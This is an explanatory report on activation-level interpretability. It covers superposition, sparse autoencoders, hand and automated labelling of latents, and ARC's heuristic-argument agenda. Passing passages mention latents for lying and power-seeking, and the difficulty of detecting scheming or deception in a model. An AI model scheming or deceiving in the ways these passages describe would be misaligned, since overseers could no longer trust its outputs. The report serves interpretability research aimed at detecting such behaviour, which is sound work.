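# Activation-level interpretability: labelling extracted features and testing whether they are the model's own

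## What is activation-level interpretability?

Activation-level interpretability tries to explain neural networks by studying the numbers they compute while processing an input. Researchers record those numbers, break them into simpler components and try to find out what each component stands for. Most of the work concerns large language models, the networks behind chatbots. It belongs to a wider field, mechanistic interpretability, which tries to explain how a trained network produces its behaviour. Such explanations are needed because developers don't write the rules that a network follows. They design a training process, which sets the network's billions of parameters. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) observes that developers almost never understand the resulting mechanisms.

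Sharkey and colleagues compare the job with reverse engineering an engine or a piece of software. An engineer takes the thing apart, forms a hypothesis about what each part does, and checks the hypothesis. Even the first step is hard with a neural network, because it isn't obvious what the parts are.

### Tokens, layers and activations

A language model predicts how a text continues. It works on tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and first looks up a vector, a fixed-length list of numbers, for each token. In a transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, this vector then passes through a stack of layers. A typical layer has two blocks. The attention block brings in information from earlier tokens, and the multilayer perceptron (MLP) block processes each token's vector separately. Each block computes an update and adds it to the vector, creating a running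 total that researchers call the residual stream. After the last layer, a final matrix converts this total into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and the scores become probabilities for the next token.

Inside the MLP, one matrix maps the incoming vector to a set of hidden units, a simple nonlinear function acts on each unit, and a second matrix maps the result back to a vector of the same length as the residual stream. The nonlinear function is often ReLU, which leaves positive numbers alone and turns negative ones into zero. Each hidden unit is a neuron, and it outputs one number for each token.

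The entries of all these matrices are the network's weights. Training sets them, and afterwards they are the same for every text. An activation is the vector that the network computes at one layer for one token, and it changes with the input. For a text of 1,000 tokens, a model with 30 layers computes 30,000 activations in the residual stream alone, counting one per layer for each token, and each may have thousands of entries. In *Weights Read and Write Features*, Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026) say that activations represent information and that weights read, transform and write it.

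### Polysemantic neurons and superposition

The neuron is the obvious candidate for a basic part, and much early work on image networks studied neurons one at a time. Some were easy to describe, such as neurons that respond to curves, but many were not. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Another neuron, in an image network, responds to the faces of cats and the fronts of cars. Neurons that respond to several things that seem unrelated are called polysemantic. An observer learns rather little from knowing that such a neuron is active.

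The leading explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that a network represents more features than it has dimensions. A feature here is a property or variable that the network represents, whether or not any method has found it. (There is no agreed formal definition. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) considers three working definitions and does not commit firmly to any.) The hypothesis assumes that a feature corresponds to a direction in the space of activations, and that the feature's strength is how far the activation extends in that direction. A 512-dimensional space has room for only 512 directions at right angles to one another, but many more that are nearly at right angles. In superposition, the network uses these nearly perpendicular directions to represent features.

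Elhage and colleagues showed that this can happen in networks small enough to inspect completely. They generated artificial inputs, each a list of features, where every feature was zero with a set probability and otherwise took a random value between 0 and 1. The network's task was to compress the list x into a shorter vector h = Wx and then recover it as ReLU(Wᵀh + b). One experiment used five features and a two-dimensional h. When the features were always present, the network stored the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the other three. When the features were equally important and each was present only 5 per cent of the time, the network stored all five, with their directions forming a regular pentagon.

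Storing an extra feature in these networks reduces the error on that feature, but its direction overlaps with those of other features. When one feature is present, the features it overlaps with appear slightly present too, which Elhage and colleagues call interference. Rare features seldom occur together, so interference seldom accumulates, and the ReLU filters out much of what remains. In a version of the network without the ReLU, superposition never reduced the overall error. The experiments prove that superposition occurs in some networks, though Elhage and colleagues thought it very unclear how much of this carries over to real networks.

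Polysemantic neurons and superposition are different things. Superposition can occur in the residual stream, where there are no neurons, and polysemantic neurons can arise without superposition, as Bricken and colleagues show with a short calculation. Take a single neuron that is either on or off, and four mutually exclusive, equally common features, each followed by a different next token. If the neuron comes on for the first feature only, the network predicts perfectly in that case and guesses among three tokens otherwise, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3, or about 0.82. If the neuron comes on for the first two features, the network always guesses between two tokens, and the loss is ln 2, or about 0.69. Training therefore favours the polysemantic neuron, because it gives the lower loss. This was one of their reasons for decomposing the activations of ordinary language models instead of trying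 to train models whose neurons each represent a single feature.

### Three directions in two dimensions

Two neurons and three features are enough to show the problem. For three equally important and equally rare features in two dimensions, the best arrangement is an equilateral triangle, as Elhage and colleagues note, which puts the directions 120 degrees apart:

d₁ = (1, 0)  
d₂ = (−0.5, 0.87)  
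d₃ = (−0.5, −0.87)

Suppose the activation is x = (−1, 1.73). (ReLU neurons cannot have negative outputs, but allowing them keeps the example two-dimensional.) Since x = 2d₂, the second feature is present with strength 2 and the others are absent. Someone who looks at the neurons sees a moderate negative number on the first and a larger positive number on the second, which wrongly suggests that two features are present. Both neurons are polysemantic. The first goes up with feature 1 and down with features 2 and 3, while the second goes up with feature 2 and down with feature 3.

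Knowing the three directions isn't enough to determine their strengths, because there are more directions than dimensions. The three directions add up to zero, so adding the same amount of each leaves the activation unchanged. Strengths of (0, 2, 0), (1, 3, 1) and (5, 7, 5) all produce x. The usual way to choose among them is sparsity, which means preferring the description with the fewest and smallest nonzero strengths, here (0, 2, 0). That preference is reasonable if features are rare, but the activations alone can't confirm this assumption about the network.

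Real cases are harder because nobody knows the directions beforehand either. The task is to find a large set of directions so that each activation is roughly the sum of a few of them. Mathematicians call this problem sparse dictionary learning, and it is older than language models.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

The standard tool for this task is the sparse autoencoder, or SAE, a small network trained to rebuild activations from a few active components out of a large dictionary. Bricken and colleagues applied it to a one-layer transformer with 512 neurons. Huben, Cunningham and colleagues (2024) pursued the same idea independently at about the same time in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*. The components are called latents. Many papers call them features, but Sharkey and colleagues note that "feature" has come to mean several things. Keeping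 the two terms separate is important when asking whether a latent matches anything in the network.

Researchers begin by choosing one site in the network, running a large body of text through it and recording the activations there. Bricken and colleagues recorded 8 billion. The language model itself stays fixed from then on. Each activation x, with d entries, goes into the encoder, which multiplies it by a matrix E, adds a vector of constants a and applies a ReLU:

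z = ReLU(Ex + a)

The result, z, is the sparse code. It has m entries, one for each latent, and m is usually much larger than d. Bricken and colleagues trained SAEs with between 512 and 131,072 latents and focused on one with 4,096, eight times the number of neurons. After training, most entries of z are zero for any given token. A latent is active when its entry is nonzero.

The decoder then rebuilds the activation from the code. Each latent has its own decoder direction, the vector that it adds to the reconstruction when it is active, and the decoder adds these up in proportion to the entries of z, together with a constant vector b:

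x̂ = b + z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + zₘdₘ

In the triangle example, let the rows of E be the three directions and let the constants be zero. The encoder takes the dot product of x = (−1, 1.73) with each direction and gets −1, 2 and −1. The two negative values are interference, and the ReLU sets them to zero. This leaves the code (0, 2, 0), from which the decoder returns 2d₂, exactly the original activation.

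An SAE has to learn these matrices, and it does so by adjusting them to reduce a loss, averaged over all the recorded activations. In the basic form that Shu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders*, set out, the loss has two terms:

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ(|z₁| + |z₂| + … + |zₘ|)

The first term is the reconstruction error, the squared distance between the activation and its rebuilt version. The second is the sparsity penalty, often called an L1 penalty, and the number λ sets its weight. Reconstruction alone would be useless as a goal, because an SAE with twice as many latents as neurons could copy every activation perfectly by assigning one latent to the positive part of each neuron and one to the negative part. Those latents would be no easier to understand than the neurons.

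The penalty rules that out in the triangle example. Suppose each feature occurs alone, with strength 2, equally often. A dictionary of the three true directions has a penalty of 2λ on every input. The copying dictionary also has a penalty of 2λ when feature 1 is present, because d₁ lies along a neuron. For each of the other two features, its penalty is (1 + 1.73)λ, or 2.73λ. Its average penalty is about 2.49λ, so the loss is lower for the true directions, even though both dictionaries can rebuild every input.

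The penalty has side effects. It applies to the size of each entry, so an SAE can lower its loss by making the entries slightly too small. With one active latent of true strength 2, the loss is (2 − z)² + λz, which is lowest at z = 2 − λ/2, below the true strength. The decoder directions also need a fixed length, usually 1. Otherwise an SAE could halve the penalty without changing the reconstruction, by halving every entry of the code and doubling every direction. Some latents also stop being active on any input during training. Bricken and colleagues periodically reset these latents to match activations that the SAE was reconstructing badly.

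Later designs mostly change how the SAE determines which latents are active. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 138 studies, describes several. Gated SAEs compute whether a latent is active separately from how large its activation is. JumpReLU SAEs learn a threshold below which a latent stays at zero. TopK SAEs keep a fixed number of the largest activations for each input and set the rest to zero. All of these designs use the same basic scheme of encoder, sparse code and decoder.

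Two numbers usually describe how well an SAE has done. L0 is the average number of latents active on one token. Explained variance is the share of the variation in the activations that the reconstruction captures:

explained variance = 1 − (total squared reconstruction error) / (total squared distance of the activations from their average)

An explained variance of 1 means perfect reconstruction. In the triangle example, ignoring the shrinkage, the dictionary with all three directions has an L0 of 1 and an explained variance of 1. Without the third latent, the SAE returns zero whenever feature 3 occurs. L0 and explained variance both fall to 0.67, so the SAE is sparser but its reconstruction is worse. For a dictionary of a given size, fewer active latents generally mean a worse reconstruction, so neither number is very informative without the other.

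Even together, they don't show whether the latents make sense, which is what people most want to know. Bricken and colleagues looked for a single measurement of whether an SAE was working but found none that was satisfactory. They relied instead on a mixture of signals, including inspecting the latents and judging whether they seemed interpretable.

A single pass through an encoder also has limits. Suppose features 1 and 2 are both present, with strengths 1 and 2. The activation is then (0, 1.73), and the encoder from the example returns (0, 1.5, 0), which misses feature 1 and underestimates feature 2. A search over all possible codes would find the right answer, (1, 2, 0), because no sparser combination rebuilds the activation exactly. Lamsiyah and colleagues discuss work on this gap between a shared encoder and a separate search for each input. Closing the gap may not always be desirable.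 Bricken and colleagues avoided stronger search methods partly because they were concerned that these might recover features the language model itself cannot access. An SAE encoder has much the same form as an MLP layer, so in their view it should have about the same ability to separate features.

One of their latents, which shows the method at its best, is active mainly on text in Arabic script. Such text makes up only 0.13 per cent of the training tokens but 81 per cent of the tokens on which the latent is active, and 98 per cent of those on which it is strongly active. No single neuron does anything similar. The latent's direction has sizeable coefficients on 27 neurons, and the neuron whose output follows it most closely responds to a mixture of non-English languages, so someone examining the 512 neurons one by one would have missed it. Bricken and colleagues chose this latent partly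 because Arabic script is easy to detect by computer, so it should not be taken as typical.

SAEs have since become a routine tool. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) provides them for all layers of Google's open Gemma 3 models, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters. Its download page lists three sites in every layer: the residual stream, which holds what all the earlier blocks have accumulated, and the outputs of the attention block and the MLP, which each hold only what that block contributes.

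### Where the subject begins and ends

An SAE looks for a sparse description of a collection of activation vectors, and its loss has no term for what the language model does with them afterwards. In January 2025 Bilal Chughtai and Lucius Bushnaq, then at Apollo Research, used this fact to define activation space interpretability as work that tries to understand a network by explaining the inputs and outputs of its layers in isolation. Their examples were SAEs, the study of individual neurons, and principal component analysis (PCA), an older statistical method that finds the directions along which a set of vectors varies most.

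PCA is a useful comparison because it shares the isolation but not the sparsity. It can't return more directions than there are dimensions, so it couldn't find three features in a plane. In the triangle example, it can't even distinguish one direction from another, because the three inputs vary equally in every direction.

Chughtai and Bushnaq defined the term to criticise the methods it covers, which they argued may describe the activations without describing the network's own computations. They contrasted these methods with ones that use more of the network's structure. A transcoder resembles an SAE but predicts an MLP's output from the MLP's input, so its latents have to capture something of what the MLP does. The transcoders in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026), which studies the Qwen-3 models, have 163,840 latents each. A cross-layer transcoder also predicts contributions to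 the outputs of later MLPs. A crosscoder uses one set of latents to reconstruct the activations of several layers. An end-to-end SAE works at a single site, but researchers train it to preserve the network's final output when its reconstruction replaces the original activation.

| Method | What it takes in | What it tries to match or explain | Covered by the narrow definition? |
|---|---|---|---|
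| Study of single neurons | One neuron's output | When the neuron is active | Yes |
| PCA | Activations at one site | As much of their variation as possible | Yes |
| SAE | Activations at one site | The same activations, with few active latents | Yes |
| Transcoder | The input of an MLP | The output of that MLP | No |
| Cross-layer transcoder | The inputs of MLPs | The outputs of those MLPs and later ones | No |
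| Crosscoder | Activations, often from several layers | Activations at several layers | No |
| End-to-end SAE | Activations at one site | The network's final output | No |
| Parameter decomposition | The weights | The weights, and the output when most parts are removed | No |

Other writers group these methods differently. Sharkey and colleagues class SAEs, transcoders and crosscoders together as sparse dictionary learning, because all of them pass activations through an encoder and a decoder with a sparse code in between. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) counts transcoders among "activation-based decomposition methods". Bushnaq co-wrote both the earlier, narrower definition and this broader usage, which are less inconsistent than they look because they make different distinctions. The earlier definition separates methods that use a layer's activations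 in isolation from methods that use more than that. The later paper separates activation-based methods from parameter decomposition, which splits the weight matrices themselves into simple parts. A transcoder uses more than an SAE does, but it still imitates the MLP with a new function fitted to recorded activations and does not take apart the MLP's weights.

From here on, this report uses "activation-level interpretability" in the narrow sense, with the SAE as the main case. The narrow sense is more useful for asking whether extracted components belong to the network, because it covers only methods that receive no information about how the network later uses an activation. Transcoders, crosscoders and end-to-end SAEs are borderline cases. They receive some of that information but may still share some of the weaknesses, as Chughtai and Bushnaq acknowledged for transcoders and crosscoders.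 Parameter decomposition falls outside both the narrow and the broad sense. The method of Cao and colleagues falls partly inside, since it decomposes activations and weights jointly and ties each weight component to the activation features it reads or writes.

### Probes and dictionaries

An older way to find meaningful directions in activations works in the opposite order: a person proposes a concept and then looks for the part of the network that corresponds to it. Sharkey and colleagues call this the concept-based approach. For example, a researcher who wants to know whether a model represents Arabic script can collect texts, mark which tokens are in Arabic script, and train a simple classifier, called a probe, to identify those tokens using only the activations. A linear probe yields a direction, just as an SAE does.

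A probe's intended meaning is therefore known from the start. But someone must first think of the concept and define it well enough to label data for it, so a probe cannot find anything that nobody was looking for. That is a serious restriction if networks represent things in ways people would not think of. Sharkey and colleagues mention a small transformer that learned modular addition, the arithmetic of a clock face, using Fourier transforms, a strategy that researchers understood only in retrospect. Contrast-consistent search relaxes the requirement a little. It looks for an axis that separates positive from negative propositions without labels for which is which, but a person still has to construct the pairs.

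A successful probe also does not show that the network uses the concept. Activations carry a lot of information about the text, and the probe may pick out some that has no effect on the output. Sharkey and colleagues recommend treating a probe's result as a hypothesis and testing it by changing the activation and observing what happens.

Training an SAE is unsupervised, meaning that it requires no labels and no list of concepts. This is the method's main attraction, since the dictionary may contain things that nobody expected. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2025), in *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control*, built dictionaries from concepts they already knew to be relevant to a task and judged SAEs against them. No list of relevant concepts exists for most of what a language model represents, and an SAE returns thousands of directions identified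 only by index numbers. The Arabic-script latent was number 3450 in a dictionary of 4,096, and people described it only after looking at the texts on which it was active.

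## Why does an extracted feature need a label, and why is labelling slow?

An SAE gives each latent an index, a decoder direction and an activation on every token, but no description of what the latent represents. The index is only a position in a list, so swapping two latents, along with their rows and columns in the SAE's matrices, would change neither the reconstruction nor the loss. For Bricken and colleagues' Arabic-script latent, number 3450, the direction is a list of 512 numbers whose three largest entries in magnitude are negative, and the activations are zero on nearly all tokens.

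Until someone works out what the latents respond to, the SAE has only replaced one list of numbers with a longer list of mostly zeros. A developer who learns that latents 3450 and 1016 were active on a token can't tell whether to be concerned, or what switching either one off would do.

### Labelling one latent by hand

Researchers usually start labelling a latent by looking at the texts on which it is most active. To find these, they run a large body of text through the language model, record the latent's activation on each token and sort the results. Latent 3450, for example, is active on Arabic, Farsi and Urdu. These languages share a script, so the latent may respond to Arabic script, whatever the language.

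The texts that activate a latent most strongly can't confirm a hypothesis about it, because the hypothesis came from them. So the researcher also looks at weaker activations. To test a latent that seemed to respond to Arabic script, Bricken and colleagues wrote a program that scores how likely text is to be in Arabic script, and compared its scores with the latent's activations. Nearly all the tokens with strong activations were in Arabic script, but only 25 per cent of those with very weak activations were. The researchers offered three possible explanations for this and did not choose between them. They thought the strong activations mattered most anyway, because in a one-layer model a latent's effect on the output is roughly proportional to its activation.

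Near misses are texts where the hypothesis predicts activity but the latent stays at zero. Latent 3450 missed five instances of the Arabic prefix "al-", which means "the", and latent 3134 was active on exactly those five. Latent 3450 also tends to miss the first half of a character that the model's vocabulary splits into two tokens, and latent 3399 is active on that half. Over 40 million tokens, the correlation between latent 3450 and the program's score was 0.74, which is high but allows for misses like these.

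A mismatch can also come from a flaw in the test. For a latent that responds to DNA sequences, the program looked for unbroken strings of the letters A, T, C and G. Bricken and colleagues examined cases where the latent and the program disagreed, and all but two were DNA sequences that the program's strict definition excluded, for example because they contained a space. Someone had to read those examples to find out whether the latent or the program was wrong.

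The next step is to estimate how far the latent raises or lowers the score of each token in the vocabulary, by multiplying its decoder direction by the matrices that come after the MLP. For latent 3450, most of these estimates are near zero. A small, separate group is far above zero, and its tokens are Arabic characters and fragments of them. This is good evidence for the hypothesis because the SAE's training didn't use the model's outputs. The calculation is less reliable in a deep model, where later layers can transform what a latent contributes.

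Finally, the researcher changes the latent's value and observes the effect on the model's output. When Bricken and colleagues set the latent to zero, the model became worse at predicting Arabic-script tokens and better at predicting punctuation that other scripts share. They also prompted the model with the numbers from 1 to 10 while holding the latent at its highest observed value, and the model generated text that matched their interpretation.

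Writing the label still involves a choice between brevity and accuracy. "Arabic script" is short and easy to remember, but "the last token of a character in Arabic script, except in some common prefixes" is closer to the latent's behaviour. The label can also describe either the input or the output. For example, one latent in a smaller dictionary is most active on the word "the" in mathematical prose, and it raises the scores of words such as "denominator". It is also active on "special" and "this", which look like errors if the label is "the word 'the' in mathematics" but make sense if it is "a mathematical noun phrase comes next".

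Latent 3450 was an easy case. The same dictionary has three latents for base64, a way of writing arbitrary data with 64 ordinary characters. One responds more to letters and another to digits, but the third, number 1544, had no obvious rule. It responded strongly to the token "ICAgICAg", which decodes to six spaces, so Bricken and colleagues decoded its top examples. They found ordinary text in these, but none in the top examples for the other two. A reader who couldn't recognise encoded spaces might have labelled all three "base64", or given up on number 1544.

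### Naming, checking and judging

Interpreting a latent by hand involves three jobs. Naming means proposing what the latent responds to or does. Checking means testing whether the name predicts the latent's behaviour on new examples and under intervention. Judging means deciding whether the latent matters for some purpose, such as assessing whether a model is safe to release. These jobs need different skills and information, so automating one doesn't automate the others.

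Checking was relatively easy for Arabic script because a computer can detect the characters, but it is harder for abstract concepts. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) applied SAEs to Claude 3 Sonnet, then Anthropic's medium-sized commercial model. For each latent they examined in detail, they sought to establish that the concept is reliably present when the latent is active, which they call specificity, and that changing the latent changes the model's behaviour in a relevant way. No simple program can detect a discussion of neuroscience, so they had a language model rate how well each text matched the proposed meaning.

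Even a well-checked label can leave it unclear whether a latent matters. Templeton and colleagues found latents related to lying, power-seeking and biological weapons, and warned against reading much into their existence. A model can represent lying without lying, so a latent correctly labelled "deception" could be active because the model is processing a spy novel. To judge whether the latent matters, someone has to know what the model was doing at the time and what behaviour would be a problem.

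### From hand-made labels to 34 million latents

People were labelling parts of neural networks well before SAEs. *Automatic Interpretation of Visual Concepts* (Meissen, Bouzid and colleagues, 2026) describes two early projects on image networks. *Network Dissection* (Bau and colleagues, 2017) matched neurons to concepts that people had already marked in a curated set of images, so a neuron could only be labelled with one of those concepts. MILAN (Hernandez and colleagues, 2022) removed that restriction by using detailed human annotations of images to train a model that writes captions for neurons.

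Bricken and colleagues relied on human judgement because they trusted no other measure of interpretability more. One of them, Adam Jermyn, rated latents and neurons without knowing which were which. They divided each unit's range of activation into 11 intervals so that Jermyn would see weak activations as well as strong ones, and he rated each sampled interval separately. He first proposed an interpretation, then gave up to 3 points for his confidence in it, 5 for its fit with the active tokens, 3 for its fit with the promoted tokens and 3 for how specific it was, for a maximum of 14. He could give one consolation point if the promoted tokens that didn't fit had clearly weaker effects. The median score was 12 for the latents' intervals and 0 for the neurons', which means that Jermyn couldn't form a hypothesis about the typical neuron.

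That is a large difference, but it comes from a single rater, who was also a co-author, and the scale covers only naming and checking. The sample was also small, with 412 intervals from 162 latents and neurons. Even if all 162 had been latents, they would have made up less than 4 per cent of the dictionary. Bricken and colleagues attributed the small sample to the amount of labour involved.

Dictionaries then became thousands of times larger. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (*Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, 2024) trained an SAE with 16 million latents on activations from OpenAI's GPT-4. They reasoned that language models learn many concepts, so an SAE must be very large to recover all the relevant ones. Templeton and colleagues' largest SAE had about 34 million latents.

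Suppose a person needs five minutes for each latent. This is an assumption, and a generous one for anything like the third base64 latent. The dictionary of 4,096 latents would take about 341 hours, or two months of full-time work. The 16 million would take 1.3 million hours. The 34 million would take

33,554,432 × 5 / 60 ≈ 2.8 million hours,

which is some 1,400 working years of 2,000 hours each.

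About 65 per cent of that SAE's latents were dead, meaning that they were not active on any of 10 million sampled tokens, but labelling only the live ones would still take nearly 500 working years. That SAE also covers only one site, the residual stream halfway through the model. Other layers and new versions of the model need their own SAEs, each with new latents to interpret. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, a project of the research group EleutherAI, therefore treats manual interpretation of every latent as infeasible and uses language models instead.

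### Why people get labels wrong

More time wouldn't solve everything, because people see patterns too readily. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) studied 25 neurons and 33 random directions in the activation space of BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018. For each, they collected the sentences with the highest activations from four corpora, and two annotators looked for a pattern in each set of sentences. The annotators found one in more than 80 per cent of the sets.

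The patterns often differed across corpora. Neuron 221 seemed to represent one simple concept in one corpus and a different one in another. On average, the annotators found about 2.5 different patterns for each neuron. A researcher with a single corpus would have found one of these patterns, labelled the neuron accordingly and had no reason to doubt the label.

Two of the three causes Bolukbasi and colleagues give are that a typical corpus covers only a narrow slice of possible English sentences, and that sentences close together in BERT's activation space tend to be similar. A made-up example in two dimensions shows how these combine. Suppose one corpus consists of recipes, near the point (3, 0), and weather reports, near (0, 3). A second consists of contracts, near (2, 2), and match reports, near (−1, 0). If a neuron measures the first coordinate, the sentences that activate it most are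 all recipes in the first corpus and all contracts in the second. Both sets look coherent, but neither "recipes" nor "contracts" describes the neuron. Random directions can look meaningful too, because most directions would also have some cluster at the far end.

The third cause is annotator error. When the sentences in a set were chosen at random, the annotators still reported a pattern 14 per cent of the time. That is far below 80 per cent, so error alone doesn't explain the patterns they reported. But in a dictionary of millions of features, the same error rate would produce many wrong labels.

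These results concern neurons and random directions, not SAE latents. Training pushes latents to activate rarely, which may make them less prone to the illusion. Bricken and colleagues also looked at weaker activations, because many polysemantic neurons appear to have one meaning if you see only the top examples. This helps, but not much if the whole corpus is narrow. The obvious remedy is to test each label on several corpora, which multiplies the work.

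The inputs that activate a feature most strongly can also be its least typical examples. Meissen and colleagues describe a feature in a model of microscope images that represents "reduced tissue staining". It may be most active on empty slides, which have little staining because they have no tissue. An observer who saw only those slides would probably label it "blank image".

More examples can't remove some labelling errors, because people choose the words. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) uses the label "borzoi detector" as an example. If a latent is active on pictures of borzois, a person who knows dog breeds will write "borzoi" and another may write "thin dog with a long nose". Both labels could fit every example in the sample even if the network responds to something people have no word for.

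### Tools that keep a person involved

Current interfaces try to reduce the number of latents a person has to read. Kerrigan, Barr and Bertini (2026), in *Exploring Text Classification Models with Sparse Autoencoders*, present SAEfarer, a tool for models that sort texts into categories. Their main example sorts news articles into world, sports, business, and science or technology, and its SAE has 6,144 latents. The user can rank these latents by their connection with a particular mistake, such as how often the articles that activate a latent are about technology but classified as business. The user can then begin with latents that have some link to a known problem. This link is only a correlation, so a latent can be common in misclassified articles without causing the errors.

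Five PhD students experienced in interpretability tried the tool, and each had 30 minutes to explore the news model. They generally found the rankings helpful but had trouble naming and checking latents. The tool showed only a few words around each active token, which was sometimes too little to reveal the concept. When a user copied one of these snippets into the tool's test box, the activations might not match the original ones, because those had also depended on the rest of the article. Some latents had no clear meaning.

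*ConceptViz* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2025) starts with a concept rather than a latent. The user types in a concept, and the system finds SAEs and latents that seem to match it. The user then reads examples, enters new sentences to see whether the latent responds, and changes the latent to see what happens to the model's output. The system uses SAEs for the 26 layers of a small Google model, with 16,384 latents per layer. Labelling all of these roughly 426,000 latents at five minutes each would take one person almost 18 years, so a search function is clearly useful. But a search can only find what somebody thought to look for, and the main advantage of SAEs over probes was that they could also find features nobody would have searched for, such as one for base64 strings that contain ordinary text.

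The example texts also limit what these tools can show. ConceptViz draws on 36,864 text segments of 128 tokens each, or about 4.7 million tokens. A latent that is active on one token in a million would have about five examples in them, and a person would have to use those same five both to name the latent and to check the name.

### Does anyone need to understand the parts?

Some researchers think that safety guarantees shouldn't depend on people understanding a network's components. The main example is the non-profit Alignment Research Center, whose website describes its subject as "formal mechanistic explanations of neural network behavior". Christiano, Neyman and Xu (2022) argue in *Formalizing the presumption of independence* that people may not be able to understand models. They contrast interpretability with heuristic arguments, which a machine could verify without any person understanding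 them.

A heuristic argument resembles a proof but produces an estimate that later arguments can overturn. Its basic rule is to treat two quantities, X and Y, as unrelated until there is a reason not to, so the expected value of XY is the expected value of X times that of Y. Suppose a model produces a dangerous output only when two of its components are active together, and each is active on 1 per cent of inputs. The default estimate is 0.01 × 0.01, or 1 in 10,000. If someone, or some program, then finds that the same earlier component switches both of them on, the estimate rises to 1 in 100, without anyone having to know what any of the components represents.

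Christiano and colleagues want a heuristic estimator, a general procedure that takes a mathematical expression and a set of such arguments and returns a best guess at the expression's value. They listed six properties it should have, and in 2022 they knew of no estimator that had them all. ARC has since developed the plan further. According to *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, a staff member's personal account, ARC hopes to detect structure in a model as training adds it, convert that structure into advice for an estimator, and use the estimator to calculate a safety-related quantity.

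If this worked, it would need no labels, which would avoid the 1,400 years of reading and the misleading top examples described above. It could also cover mechanisms for which people have no words. A commenter on the post *Obstacles in ARC's agenda* raised the difficulty of deciding what to explain. An explanation can't cover everything a large network does. It would have to cover scheming, where a model pursues hidden aims, but leave out countless other things that, like scheming, contribute nothing to the model's measured performance.

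A more general reply is that a mechanism has no meaning for safety until somebody connects it to things in the world. *Understanding AI from the Inside* similarly argues that people can know how a model refuses harmful requests without knowing what the model should value. ARC's plan has the same requirement, since the estimator needs a description of the inputs the model will meet and a definition of the quantity to estimate. People have to supply both, or at least approve them.

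This reply is convincing about judging but not about naming and checking. If the quantity is the chance that a model's code will delete a user's files, a program can define it from the output alone, and nobody has to label any latents. Deception is harder to define this way because a false statement may be an honest mistake. The definition has to refer to what the model represents as true, and somebody must then establish which parts of the network represent it.

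## Can language models write the labels instead?

Much of the work of naming a latent is reading short texts and working out what they have in common, which language models do quickly and cheaply. Most automated labelling builds on a method from OpenAI's *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (Bills, Cammarata and colleagues, 2023), which used GPT-4 to label all 307,200 neurons of GPT-2 XL, an older model with 1.5 billion parameters. The same procedure works for SAE latents and anything else that outputs one number per token.

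### Explain, simulate and compare

Besides the model under study, the procedure uses an explainer and a simulator, and GPT-4 served as both. The explainer reads texts that activate a neuron, along with the neuron's activation on each token, and writes a short label. The simulator receives only the label and a text, and predicts the neuron's activation on each token. In their course notes *Automated Interpretability*, Atkinson and Feucht (2024) report that the team ran 50,000 texts through GPT-2 XL and showed the explainer the 20 that activated the neuron most.

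This test is called simulation scoring, and the label's score is the correlation between the predicted and real activations. Suppose a neuron's activations on the five tokens of "Kim drank coffee this morning" are (0, 0, 8, 0, 2). Given the label "hot drinks", the simulator predicts (0, 0, 10, 0, 0), and the correlation is 0.97. Given the vaguer label "drinking", it predicts (0, 10, 10, 0, 0), and the correlation drops to 0.53.

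A real score covers many texts. Random texts are a poor test on their own because most neurons are rarely active, so a random sample may contain little activity to predict. Bills and colleagues therefore also reported "top-and-random" scores, which combine random texts with those that activate the neuron most.

Correlation doesn't reveal whether the label captures what the neuron does for the model. For that, the team had a second test, ablation scoring, which replaces the neuron's real activations with the simulated ones and measures how much the model's output changes:

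ablation score = 1 − (change in output with simulated activations) / (change in output with the neuron's average activation)

A score of 1 means that the simulation can replace the neuron without changing the output, and 0 means that it does no better than a constant. Because this test takes a lot of compute, the team mostly used correlation instead, after finding that it was a reasonable proxy.

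The results were poor for most neurons. Just over 1,000 labels, or about 0.3 per cent, scored at least 0.8. In layer 10, which the team used for comparisons, the average top-and-random score was 0.147. Scores were generally lower for neurons in later layers, and much lower when the model under study was larger. The team also had contractors write labels, and OpenAI acknowledged in a summary with the same title that GPT-4's were worse. GPT-4 was also worse than people at simulating, so some of the low scores may reflect poor simulation rather than poor labels.

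Polysemantic neurons are another likely reason, since no short label can fit a neuron that responds to several unrelated things. Bills and colleagues tested this by searching for better directions in layer 10. They started from a random direction, had GPT-4 label it, adjusted the direction to fit the simulated activations more closely, and repeated the process. These directions scored 0.718 on average. The search was designed to raise the score, so a high number is not surprising, but it does suggest that the choice of neurons was part of the problem. (Even the neuron labels in which GPT-4 was most confident had high error rates, according to *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023).)

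### Labelling latents by the million

SAE latents are easier to label than neurons, but there are far more of them. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (Paulo, Mallen and colleagues, 2025) keeps the explainer but replaces simulation with tests that need less compute. The EleutherAI team applied this pipeline to SAEs for Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B, two mid-sized open models, and released the code as a library called Delphi.

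The pipeline first records every latent's activations over 10 million tokens of web text. The explainer, Llama 3.1 70B, is then given 40 excerpts of 32 tokens each for each latent, with the active tokens marked and their activation strengths listed. Some latents are active too rarely to provide much evidence. In one SAE with 131,000 latents per layer, about 30 per cent of the latents were active no more than 200 times in the sample, and half of those were never active. The excerpts are also too short to show patterns that depend on a longer stretch of text.

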